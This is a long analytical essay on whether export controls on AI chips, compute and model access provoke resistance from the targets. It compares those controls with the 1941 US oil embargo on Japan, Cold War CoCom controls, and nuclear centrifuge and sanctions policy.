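# Whether restricting compute or model access provokes the resistance it aims to prevent

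## What counts as a restriction provoking resistance

Governments restrict trade in strategic goods to keep rivals from becoming dangerous. They usually do this through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before supplying goods, technology or services to certain foreign users. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. People argued over such measures long before AI, including restrictions on oil for Japan in 1941 and on nuclear technology and computers during the Cold War. Critics hold that a state cut off from something it needs will smuggle it, build its own, retaliate or even go to war, leaving the restricting government with a stronger and angrier rival. Defenders reply that the rival was going to build its own anyway, that it is less dangerous if it succeeds later, and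 that denial can sometimes keep the peace.

The restricting state is the government that denies or limits access. The target is the state, company or group that loses access against its will. A government that signs a treaty and gives up a weapon in return for something it wants is therefore not a target, even if inspectors then watch it closely.

### What a state can withhold

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, whether owned or rented. It depends on chips, and advanced chips are easy to restrict because very few companies can make them. A government with power over three or four firms can cut off a buyer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long survey of the case for governing AI through its hardware, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced generations of chips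 in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The survey also reports that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for the processors that go into AI data centres.

A target that can't buy chips can still try to make its own, which a ban on chipmaking machines is meant to prevent. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a target can't replace them quickly.

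Rented compute is harder to police. Most AI developers rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, which may be in a third country. The owner can disconnect a customer immediately, but only if the owner knows who the customer is and has a reason to act. US export controls also did not cover such rentals until a rule of November 2026. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export because nothing ships to the user.

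A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can withdraw that access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, to get a licence before any foreign person used its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that legal commentators saw this as the first use of export controls against a running model.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and a file of them is the model. A restriction on access to the weights can work while the developer keeps the file secret, unless someone steals it. Once the developer publishes it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the restriction is close to meaningless, because copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. Chips are harder to share, because two users can't use the same capacity at the same time.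 A downloaded model still needs chips to run, and a large model serving many people needs a great many, so chip controls still place some limits on what a target can do with weights it already has.

Weapons technology involves both cases. Inspectors can count uranium and the chemical ingredients of nerve agents, and states license their sale, but people can pass on designs and know-how in files or from memory.

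### What targets do about it

Resistance is anything a target does to defeat or punish a restriction. It comes in five forms.

- Evasion means getting the denied thing anyway, through smugglers, front companies or a data centre abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls presuppose an ability to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, to spot diversion through third countries and to stop the same user from renting equivalent power. The controls themselves supply none of these abilities.
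- Substitution means replacing the denied thing with a domestic or third-country product, or with a method that needs less of it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did some of this when it built efficient models on the H800, a chip that complied with the US limits of the time, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes.
- Retaliation means harming the restricting state in return. China has put export controls of its own on raw materials for chipmaking.
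- Realignment means moving towards other suppliers or partners, and third countries do it as well as targets. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation: the United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, an ally, paid for a system of its own.
- Force runs from seizing a source of supply to full-scale war.

These forms of resistance overlap. A Chinese factory that buys a Japanese machine instead of an American one is substituting, but a hundred factories doing so for ten years amounts to realignment. Evasion can also be legal. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* noted in January 2026 that the controls did not prevent users in a restricted country from renting offshore chips, as long as no sanction named those users.

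Much of the response to a restriction doesn't depend on hostility. When a restriction keeps foreign chips out of a market, domestic chipmakers gain customers they could not have won in open competition, and they would expand even if their government took no offense. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists this stronger incentive for domestic producers among the drawbacks of denial, separately from geopolitical tension. Provocation is narrower, covering only a threat or harm that raises the target's will to resist instead of lowering it. The distinction matters because a restricting state might calm an alarmed government with promises, but those promises would not take away the domestic chipmakers' new customers.

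### Resistance is common, backlash is a comparison

Almost any restriction that has a real effect will meet some resistance, so a list of smuggling cases and new factories is weak evidence of backlash. Critics need to show that the resistance was strong enough to leave the restricting state worse off, judged by its own aim, than if it had imposed no restriction. That requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the restriction.

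Suppose a target would reach some dangerous capability in ten years. Denying it foreign chips adds three years but also provokes a domestic effort that would not otherwise have happened, and that effort shortens the delay.

| Invented case | Years until the target has the capability | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10 | none |
| Restriction, no extra effort | 13 | 3 years |
| Restriction, extra effort saves 1 year | 12 | 2 years |
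| Restriction, extra effort saves 4 years | 9 | minus 1 year |

The third row shows resistance without backlash. The target has built factories and its ministers have made speeches about self-reliance, but the restricting state has still gained two years. The last row shows backlash, because the target arrives a year sooner than it would have without the restriction. Looking at the factories might not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

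The table omits retaliation, which a government that cares about its security as a whole would have to count against a restriction even where the delay is real. It also covers only one capability. Factories that saved a single year the first time will still be there for the next generation of the technology, so a restriction can show a net delay after five years and a net loss after fifteen. Arguments about chips increasingly depend on how long the delay lasts. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls, observed in May 2026 that the debate had moved from whether chip controls can contain China to how long they can prolong its catching up. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* acknowledges that the controls make chips harder to get and more expensive in the short term, but finds little current or historical evidence that the resulting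 gap will last.

A restriction can also fail without provoking resistance. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that limits on high-end chips miss many military uses of AI. They cite the Ukrainian military, which uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200, a high-end data-centre chip. If they are right, a state could enforce its chip controls perfectly, provoke nobody and still not get the security it wanted. Showing that a restriction failed in this way takes different evidence from showing that it caused a backlash.

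### Why the record is hard to read

Governments impose restrictions on states they already regard as rivals, and rivals arm, spy and look for other suppliers with or without an embargo. So hostility after a restriction may just be a continuation of the hostility that led to it.

Research on economic sanctions has dealt with a version of this selection problem for decades. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) asks why governments keep using sanctions that scholars consider ineffective. He argues that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has every reason to concede when threatened. Most successes should therefore come before sanctions are imposed, and the sanctions that go into force are the hard cases. Nooruddin (2002) tested a related idea with a statistical model that jointly estimates whether a state imposes sanctions and whether they succeed. He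 found that the unmeasured factors that push states to impose sanctions are negatively related to success. A study that looks only at imposed sanctions will therefore underestimate how well sanctions work.

It is less clear how far this carries over to chips. Sanctions usually come with a demand, and the target can end them by giving way. A control meant to slow a rival's technology often comes with no demand, so there may be no threat stage at which a willing target could give way and avoid it. There is probably also a bias in the other direction, because a government that fears severe retaliation may decide not to restrict at all, and the cases that would have gone worst then never enter the record. Nobody has a good estimate of the net effect of these biases for technology controls.

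Targets also had plans of their own before the restrictions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports the worry that the controls were speeding China towards an independent chip supply, and the reply that China was working towards independence long before October 2022. In the invented example, suppose denial would have delayed the target to year 16 if it had no domestic chip programme. Its existing programme brings that down to year 13, and the effort provoked by denial brings it down to year 12. An observer who credits the restriction with all the domestic progress will conclude that denial delayed the target by three years but provoked work that saved four, and will report backlash. Three of those four years came from the existing programme, so the provoked effort saved only one, and the result is still a net delay of two years, from year 10 to year 12.

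Targets see restrictions coming, so even the period before a restriction is an unreliable baseline. China reportedly stockpiled chipmaking equipment and materials ahead of expected controls. Such purchases look like ordinary trade in the statistics, but they are early resistance.

Whether a restriction has caused backlash also depends on what the restricting state wanted, because backlash means ending up worse off by its own aim, and governments tend to have several. If the aim is delay, the restriction succeeds if the target gets the capability late. If the aim is denial, the target must never get it, so a two-year delay counts as failure. If the aim is bargaining, the restriction succeeds if the state can trade it away for something better. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026), Triolo, a technology consultant and critic of the US controls, finds at least three purposes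 behind them: to keep technology from adversaries' militaries and security services, to preserve an American lead, and to shape global supply chains. He complains that the government did no cost-benefit analysis before October 2022, and he holds that the controls have demonstrably accelerated Chinese alternatives. That acceleration may well be real, but it amounts to backlash only if it exceeds the delay, and an observer can't work that out without first deciding which aim to count.

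A government's aims for a restriction can also change after it takes effect. In December 2025 the US administration authorised sales of the H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie interpret this as a shift from reducing a threat to bargaining over industrial advantage. Earning money from the chip's sale can count as success if the control exists to create leverage, but not if it exists to keep the chip from a rival.

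### Why a defensive measure can look like an attack

Two ideas from international relations explain why targets may resist even when the restricting state means no harm. The older is the security dilemma, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that size inevitably threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. The threat remained even if British leaders sincerely wanted nobody to feel insecure.

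A chip control fits the pattern because the target sees the restricting state's precaution against a future weapon as proof that a foreign government can switch off part of its economy. Jervis also notes that countries which are not self-sufficient try to control their sources of supply, and that this motive would disappear if an international authority could guarantee access. No such authority exists, and each restriction reminds importers that they lack this guarantee. The reaction should depend on how exposed the target is. In Jervis's account, a state can wait to see what the other side does if it could survive being cheated, but must act on the first ambiguous sign if one blow could ruin it. A target with a large stockpile and other suppliers has less reason for desperate measures than one with a few months' stock.

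The security dilemma depends on doubt about motives, either because states cannot see each other's intentions or because those intentions may change. The commitment problem can arise without such doubt. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and each prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. They understand each other perfectly, but without a sheriff neither can rely on a bargain to live in peace, because neither can bind himself not to shoot later.

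Commitment problems between states often come from a shift in power. A rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. The declining state may then prefer to start a preventive war now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon set out this mechanism formally, and Powell (2006) found it at work in other commitment problems too. Restrictions can be a response to a shift in power or a cause of one. A state may deny chips to a rising rival because it does not trust the rival's promises, and it may regard the denial as a substitute for something worse. If the denial works, it shifts power toward the restricting state, and the target has to consider what that state will do with its lead.

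The two ideas call for different remedies. Convincing evidence of peaceful intent can ease a misreading of motives. It does not help much with a commitment problem, because the target may already accept that the restricting state is sincere today. The target instead needs an assurance that it will not suffer harm or further pressure if it complies, and some reason to think that assurance will hold after the balance of power has moved.

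## The oil embargo on Japan, 1940 to 1941

In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets, and within weeks it had stopped selling Japan oil. On 7 December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. People who think restriction can cause war cite this case more than any other. The sequence of events supports them, but the embargo was itself a response to Japan's ten years of conquering its neighbours.

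### From scrap metal to oil

Japan seized Manchuria, in north-east China, in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. American firms kept selling it war materials for about three more years. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), a study for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, traces the restrictions that followed. The United States ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940. In July Congress gave President Roosevelt power to restrict exports that mattered to national defence, and he banned the sale to Japan of high-octane aviation fuel, some lubricants and certain grades of steel and scrap iron. In September, the month Japan allied with Germany and Italy in the Tripartite Pact, he extended the ban to all scrap iron. Bans on iron ore and steel followed in December, and on copper, nickel and other metals in January 1941. Japanese steelmakers had to draw down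 their stockpiles and run their mills well below capacity.

Other oil products stayed off the list. By Record's figures, Japan imported about 90% of its oil and got 75 to 80% of those imports from the United States, which therefore supplied roughly 70% of the oil Japan used. Financial History (2020) puts the share at 80%. The only other convenient source was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, and Japan's talks with the Dutch about buying more failed in June 1941. In October 1940, Roosevelt had told Secretary of State Cordell Hull that cutting off oil would force Japan to attack the Dutch colony.

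On 2 July 1941 Japan's leaders decided to take bases in the south of French Indochina, from which their forces could reach British Malaya and the Dutch oilfields. Roosevelt froze Japanese assets on 26 July, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies did the same within a day.

Under the freeze, Japan could still legally buy oil, but a buyer needed an export licence and then, as Friar Musings' *The Financial Freeze* (2026) explains, approval from a Foreign Funds Control Committee to release the dollars to pay. Roosevelt meant to let reduced shipments through. He told a cabinet colleague that he had a noose around Japan's neck and would give it a jerk now and then. But Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau at the Treasury, who handled the applications, had wanted punitive sanctions for years, and according to Record they used the procedure to refuse every Japanese request. Roosevelt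 learned in August, after a conference with Churchill, that no oil was moving. He let the stoppage stand, for reasons that remain unclear. He may have thought a reversal would look like a retreat, or come to see war as certain.

In *Bankrupting the Enemy* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2023 edition), the retired finance executive Edward Miller draws on declassified Treasury and Federal Reserve records to argue that the United States deliberately pushed Japan into international bankruptcy to deter its aggression. Japan still had gold, but it could no longer sell it to the US Treasury, the only open gold market after 1939. According to the bookseller SureShot Books' summary of Miller's argument, Acheson defeated a temporary measure that Roosevelt meant to bring Japan to its senses. Lehmann (2009) considers the embargo purposeful rather than something Washington slipped into, and traces it to a policy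 towards Japan's economic weaknesses that went back to the years after the First World War. The disagreement matters most for the first few weeks, because from August Roosevelt knew what his officials had done and could have undone it.

Officials in Washington didn't agree on what the embargo was for. Acheson later described the aim as limiting Japanese military action in Asia. He recognised the danger of provoking Japan but thought any rational Japanese leader would expect an attack on the United States to end in disaster. The heads of the army and navy, George Marshall and Harold Stark, preferred restraint in the Pacific because they considered Germany the greater threat. Record also reports some evidence that Roosevelt toughened his policy after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June, hoping to turn Japan away from Siberia. If he did, that aim conflicted with the others, because Japan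 would then look to the Dutch oilfields instead.

### How a falling stock set a date

Japanese leaders had thought there was at most an even chance of a full economic break, according to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a postwar Japanese history written from the navy's standpoint. They now had to work out how long their oil would last.

Outsiders had to guess how much oil Japan held. *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (Warships Research, 2024) includes a June 1941 report by an American naval attaché in Tokyo, who had estimates of total stocks from 6 million to 10.8 million tons and thought the higher figure nearer the truth. A Dutch source told him that Japan used about 5 million tons of crude a year, or some 420,000 tons a month, plus 940,000 tons of gasoline a year. Japanese planners based their work that autumn on a stock of 8.4 million tons. At the Dutch source's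 rate for crude, that stock would last 20 months, which is consistent with Record's figure of 18 to 24 months of normal consumption.

Some estimates from inside the Japanese government were far more alarming. On 29 July the Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) estimated that Japan would need new supplies of crude in four to six months and of heavy oil in six weeks, though it excluded military stocks. In September the board's president, Suzuki, warned in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (1941) that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed civilians. He may also have excluded military stocks, because two months later Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, still expected the armed forces to have enough petroleum for two years.

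Japan could not wait until its oil had nearly run out, because capturing oilfields takes time and uses oil. Suzuki thought the armed forces could secure the key points in the south in three or four months, extract some petroleum after about six, and make full use of the area only after two years. On 30 October the Planning Board presented its calculation for a war starting in early December. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a companion to the navy history, gives the calculation's stocks and planned output, from which the implied use can be found by subtraction.

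| Year of war | Stock at start (million tons) | Planned output from the south | Stock at end | Implied use | Implied use per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.40 | 0.85 | 2.55 | 6.70 | 0.56 |
| Second | 2.55 | 2.60 | 0.15 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| Third | 0.15 | 5.30 | 0.70 | 4.75 | 0.40 |

Under the plan, Japan would barely have enough oil. At the end of the second year, it would have about 11 days' supply left in the home islands, plus whatever the navy had stored at advanced bases.

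The board also considered waiting until March, but concluded that after four more months of consumption, demand would exceed supply by the middle of the second year and Japan could not go on fighting. A rough check gives a similar result. Four months at the Dutch source's rate would use about 1.7 million tons, so Japan would start the war with 6.7 million, finish the first year with 0.9 million and run out four or five months into the second. Japan had well over a year's supply in July 1941, but by the planners' figures it had only months left to start a war it could sustain.

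Japan had other reasons for haste besides oil. Its navy had about 70% of the American navy's tonnage in late 1941. Japanese planners correctly projected from both sides' building programmes that this would fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. The chiefs of staff also worried about the weather, and they wanted the southern campaign mostly finished by mid-March in case the Soviet Union attacked. On 24 September they told the government to choose between peace and war by 15 October.

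The government had already set a deadline for diplomacy. At a conference before the Emperor on 6 September, ministers agreed to complete war preparations by early October. According to a translation in the records of the Tokyo war crimes tribunal, *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, they would decide on war "forthwith" if talks showed no prospect of success by then. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, still hoped for a settlement and told his colleagues on 12 October that he could not take responsibility for a war while he had confidence in the talks. Tojo, then war minister, saw no chance of agreement because the Americans wanted Japanese troops out of China. Accounts differ on the foreign minister, Teijiro Toyoda. In the cabinet secretary's minutes, he would not commit himself, but in a record described by JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, he said there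 was room for agreement.

Konoye's cabinet resigned four days later. The Emperor told Tojo, who succeeded him, to reconsider the question without being bound by the September decision. The new cabinet met daily and reached much the same conclusion. On 5 November it set the start of hostilities for early December unless negotiators reached agreement by the start of 1 December. On 13 November the ambassador in Washington, Kichisaburo Nomura, advised his government to be patient for another month or two, until the course of the world war was clearer. This was good advice, since by mid-January Japan would have known that the German attack on Moscow had failed, but the oil timetable left little room for waiting.

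### What Japan would have had to give up

In return for restoring trade, the United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China as well as Indochina, and to abandon in practice its alliance with Germany and Italy. To Japan's leaders, that meant giving up everything they had gained on the mainland since 1937, in a war that had already killed 180,000 of the army's soldiers.

Japan made two offers in November. Under Plan A it would keep troops in parts of North China, in Mongolia and on Hainan island, and withdraw the rest within two years of a peace with China. Plan B was a stopgap under which neither country would advance further in South-East Asia, Japan could move its forces from southern to northern Indochina, and the United States would restore trade and supply oil. Record criticises Washington for refusing even a temporary return to the position before July, which Marshall and Stark favoured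 as a way to gain time. But Japan also wanted the United States to stop aiding Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of the Chinese government fighting Japan, and Tokyo told Nomura that this was an indispensable part of the bargain.

Hull rejected Plan B on 26 November and gave Japan terms that included withdrawing from China and supporting no Chinese government but Chiang's. Nomura reported Hull as saying that he did not insist on immediate withdrawal and that the terms were only a proposal, but ministers in Tokyo took them as final. At the 1 December conference that approved war, the president of the Emperor's Privy Council asked whether "China" in the American terms included Manchuria. The foreign minister replied that he was not sure but believed it did. The participants then signed the decision for war without settling whether peace would require Japan to give up Manchuria too.

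Clearer terms might not have been enough, because Japan would have had to give up territory first and then trust Washington to keep selling it oil. A paper for the September conference had argued that if Japan made concessions, a better-armed United States would only demand more. Neither side had offered an assurance that could solve this commitment problem.

### Cause, trigger or consequence

Several of the historians Record quotes treat the embargo as the cause of the war. Bruce Russett held that the attack on Pearl Harbor would not have happened without it, and Roland Worth held that it led directly to the attack. Akira Iriye emphasised its psychological effect on Japanese leaders, who could no longer put off choosing between war and retreat.

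Scott Sagan's 1988 article on the origins of the war challenged the idea that Japan's decision to go to war was simply mad. As Record reports, Sagan found a "prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives" and a decision that was rational by the usual standard of pursuing consistent aims. Japanese leaders held 56 liaison conferences bearing on the decision between April and December 1941. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites Sagan for the point that a weaker state may fight because it fears its position will get worse. If this is right, the Japanese did weigh the costs, and Acheson's reasoning failed because he considered how bad war would be for Japan but gave too little thought to how bad the embargo had made peace.

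Others see the embargo as at most the trigger for a war that was already coming. The policy Japan's leaders adopted on 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, included preparations for war with Britain and the United States and accepted the risk of it. Noguchi (2007), in *Theory of Power Shifts and the Pacific War*, argues that only the shifting balance of power explains the timing. The naval projections support his view, since they suggest Japan was close to its best moment for a war whether or not it could buy oil.

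Japan's acceptance of the risk of war does not show that it had already chosen war. In March 1941 the navy had only a very rough study of total war against Britain and the United States, and the two navy histories date its work on a combined plan against the Americans, British and Dutch to the weeks after the freeze. Both histories come from writers with an obvious interest in presenting the war as forced on Japan, and training for the Pearl Harbor raid had begun early in the year. But the October minutes show the prime minister still arguing for negotiation, which is hard to reconcile with a decision for war in July.

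On a third view, the embargo resulted mainly from Japanese expansion. Record calls Japan's aggression the root cause of the war, though he thinks American policy provoked the attack. The war in China also deepened Japan's dependence on American oil, which made the embargo so dangerous. The National Interest's *How Imperial Japan's War on China Led to War with America* (2021) accepts that compromise might have prevented the Pacific War, but only by enabling an occupation estimated to have killed three to five million Chinese civilians.

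Liberals have long argued that trade makes war less likely because both sides have something to lose. Realists, who put security first, reply that dependence makes a state vulnerable and tempts it to seize what it needs. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the fullest statement of his theory of trade expectations, Dale Copeland argues that either can be true. Dependence gives a state's leaders a reason for peace if they expect trade to continue, but a reason to fight while they still can if they expect to lose it.

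Suppose a state gains 10 units from trade and would lose 20 if it were cut off. If its leaders see a 90% chance that trade will continue, the expected value of staying at peace is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. If they see only a 20% chance, it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20, or −14. Current trade is the same in both cases, so someone looking only at that would miss the danger of war.

On Copeland's account, the limits of 1940 mattered before the oil stopped because each one gave Tokyo another reason to expect worse. Record supports part of this, finding that Japanese leaders feared harsher sanctions when they chose to move into southern Indochina. That move brought on the freeze. The embargo was a consequence of Japanese expansion, which earlier restrictions had helped push south. The theory is less convincing on why the expansion began. Japan invaded China in 1937 while it could still buy American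 oil and scrap, so Copeland has to trace its pessimism back to the trade barriers of the early 1930s. Expectations are also hard to measure separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

The embargo explains when Japan went to war much better than it explains Japan's ambitions. Japan needed Dutch oil and could have attacked the Dutch and British colonies alone. It attacked Pearl Harbor as well because its navy insisted, perhaps wrongly, that the United States would fight for those colonies anyway. Just before the attack, Roosevelt privately promised Britain that the United States would fight, but he had no clear way to get a declaration of war through Congress. In August, the House had voted to extend conscription by a single vote.

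Roosevelt wanted to avoid a Pacific war while he dealt with Germany, and by that standard the embargo seems to have backfired. The naval figures strengthen this conclusion, because each year of peace would have left the United States stronger relative to Japan. If war was certain anyway, the embargo could be seen as a success, because it meant Japan entered the war with a limited stock of fuel. Record thinks the embargo made sense only if war was certain.

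### What made the case extreme

The embargo gave Japan's leaders a deadline, because the navy could not operate once its oil ran out. A ban on durable goods would not have had this effect, since machines bought before a ban keep working. Japan also lost all its main suppliers within days, because the Dutch and British acted with the Americans, and its own programme to make liquid fuel from coal had failed. A target with another willing seller, or an expensive but workable substitute, has time to adapt.

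Japan could also hope to replace the embargoed oil by force. The oilfields in the Dutch East Indies were within reach and poorly defended, and Japanese planners expected them to produce within months of capture. Many targets of restrictions have nothing comparable to seize, or would destroy the value of what they seized by fighting over it. Japan was also already at war, and serving officers held at least six of the eight main seats in the liaison conferences. A civilian government at peace might have accepted hardship rather than take the same risk.

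Washington was responsible for other features. It asked Japan to give up its empire in return for oil, left Tokyo unsure whether that included Manchuria, and never told Japan plainly that an attack on the Dutch or British would mean war. It also cut off the supply completely, which Roosevelt had not intended. If the United States had sold Japan half the crude Japan was using, the same stock would have lasted about 40 months at the peacetime rate instead of 20. Japan might then have made its decision after the German advance had stalled and the American fleet had grown. Its leaders would still have resented depending on rationed American oil, and escaping that dependence was one reason they wanted an empire, but they would not have had to decide by December.

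## Denying nuclear technology, computers and encryption, 1949 to 2026

Japan went to war about four months after the United States froze its assets, but the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc lasted 44 years without either side going to war over it. Most later attempts to deny a technology have also been slow, so the main question is what the target built, bought or stole in the meantime.

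### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

In late 1949 the United States and its West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed on lists of arms, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses, and each government then licensed its own exporters. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, CoCom restricted machines and blueprints, whereas the American order to Anthropic in June 2026 restricted a running service.

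Allied governments often wanted the trade more than Washington did. In 1962 the United States persuaded NATO to stop selling the Soviet Union large steel pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe, and West German firms had to abandon signed contracts. The pipeline opened perhaps a year late, and by then Soviet mills had learned to make the pipe. When the Reagan administration tried in 1982 to stop European firms from supplying a Siberian gas pipeline, their governments told them to honour their contracts, and Washington gave up within months.

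In computing, the Soviet Union responded by copying. Soviet engineers had designed respectable machines of their own, but at the end of the 1960s the government decided to clone IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first clones appeared in the early 1970s. This form of substitution guaranteed a lag, because the engineers could not start copying a machine until IBM had released it.

The Soviet Union also evaded the controls. Between 1982 and 1984, the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg and a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba secretly supplied a Leningrad shipyard with computer-controlled milling machines for shaping submarine propellers. American officials said the machines made Soviet submarines much quieter and harder to find. Some analysts replied that the submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived.

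Nobody has a convincing figure for how much of the Soviet lag CoCom caused. Central planning gave factory managers little reason to adopt new designs, and Soviet industry struggled to make reliable chips even with Western equipment, so the embargo probably lengthened a delay that would have existed anyway. There is little sign that it provoked a backlash. The Soviet government already regarded the West as its main enemy and put military industry first, so the embargo could do little to increase its hostility.

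Exporters bore much of the cost. A panel of the US National Academies estimated in 1987 that export controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. CoCom closed in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its members share control lists but can't veto each other's sales.

### Whether a state can build a centrifuge alone

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and a weapon usually needs about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift to the wall, leaving the gas near the middle a little richer in uranium-235. Each machine raises the share only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them.

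The United States was denying other countries centrifuges well before the machines worked properly. In the early 1950s, Brazil tried to buy some from a German firm, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified American records. American occupation authorities refused, although the machines had so little capacity that Brazil would have needed many years to make enough material for a weapon.

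Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviets had captured after the war, soon helped them develop a much better centrifuge, which was short and simpler than anything the Americans or Germans were working on. In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission hired him to reproduce it at the University of Virginia. The commission then paid Union Carbide, an industrial contractor, to find out how easily other countries could do the same. According to the nuclear scientist Scott Kemp, as cited by the National Security Archive, a team of no more than 15 people mastered the technology within 15 months.

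*Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, also from the National Security Archive, reports Union Carbide's finding that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small plant and enrich enough uranium for a few weapons. The company added that such a country would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly.

Kemp (2014) makes a general case against supply controls in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. He argues that nearly any state can now make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or export-controlled parts. His evidence is the record of centrifuge development in twenty countries, together with formerly secret American and British studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human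 resources".

This is because the controlled technology stayed the same while manufacturing improved everywhere. A machine that needed the best engineering of 1960 needed only ordinary engineering by the 1980s. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. A state must still know how to run a research programme, and he thinks internal disorder held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He also allows that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

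The states that caused most alarm, however, had outside help. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), which Kemp co-wrote six years earlier, traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Iraq's experience suggests why they wanted the help. Iraq began its centrifuge programme in 1987 with an old, inefficient American design that had been published, and by early 1988 it was having trouble making the parts and running the test machines, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. A German firm, H+H, became one of Iraq's most important contacts.

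Kemp is probably right that a competent state can do without imports, but doing without them may well take longer. On this evidence, supply controls caused delays that shrank over the decades, and led to a good deal of substitution and smuggling. Kemp shows that the controls could no longer prevent a centrifuge programme, but he does not show that they caused backlash, in the sense of making states get centrifuges sooner or want weapons more.

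Most of the countries on Kemp's list also never built a bomb. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and stopped there. Kemp's explanation is that countries with strong economic and security ties to the United States had more to lose than to gain by building one, especially if nobody was threatening them. The scholar who has done most to defend American pressure makes a similar argument.

### Threatening to cut off everything else

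Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, studied what happens when the United States threatens to cut a state's trade, aid and military support if that state seeks nuclear weapons. The state keeps all three as long as it doesn't seek them.

The threat of US sanctions became believable only in the late 1970s. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and from 1976 Congress passed laws requiring penalties for states that took certain steps towards a weapon. These laws made it harder for a president to overlook a friendly state's programme. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) tests their effect using a worldwide sample of states from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of US nonproliferation sanctions. It finds that states that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start weapons programmes after the policy changed. His later book measures dependence by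 trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country.

Nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, according to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller's research. After 1980 only Iran and Iraq did, and neither depended much on the United States. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concludes that sanctions largely account for the decline because they deterred states from starting programmes.

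Yet sanctions look ineffective if one counts only the cases where the United States imposed them. Once a programme was under way, they succeeded in three of 22 cases, or about 14%, according to Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, as reported in a review symposium by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea since 2002.

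An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 21 states want nuclear weapons, and 15 of them depend on American trade and protection. The United States credibly threatens to sanction any state that starts a weapons program. Fourteen of the 15 never start one. The fifteenth doubts the threat, starts a program, and gives it up when it is sanctioned. The six states that don't depend on the United States start programs and continue them despite the sanctions.

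| Invented case | States | Sanctioned | Without a bomb programme at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent, believed the threat | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Dependent, doubted the threat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not dependent | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 7 | 15 |

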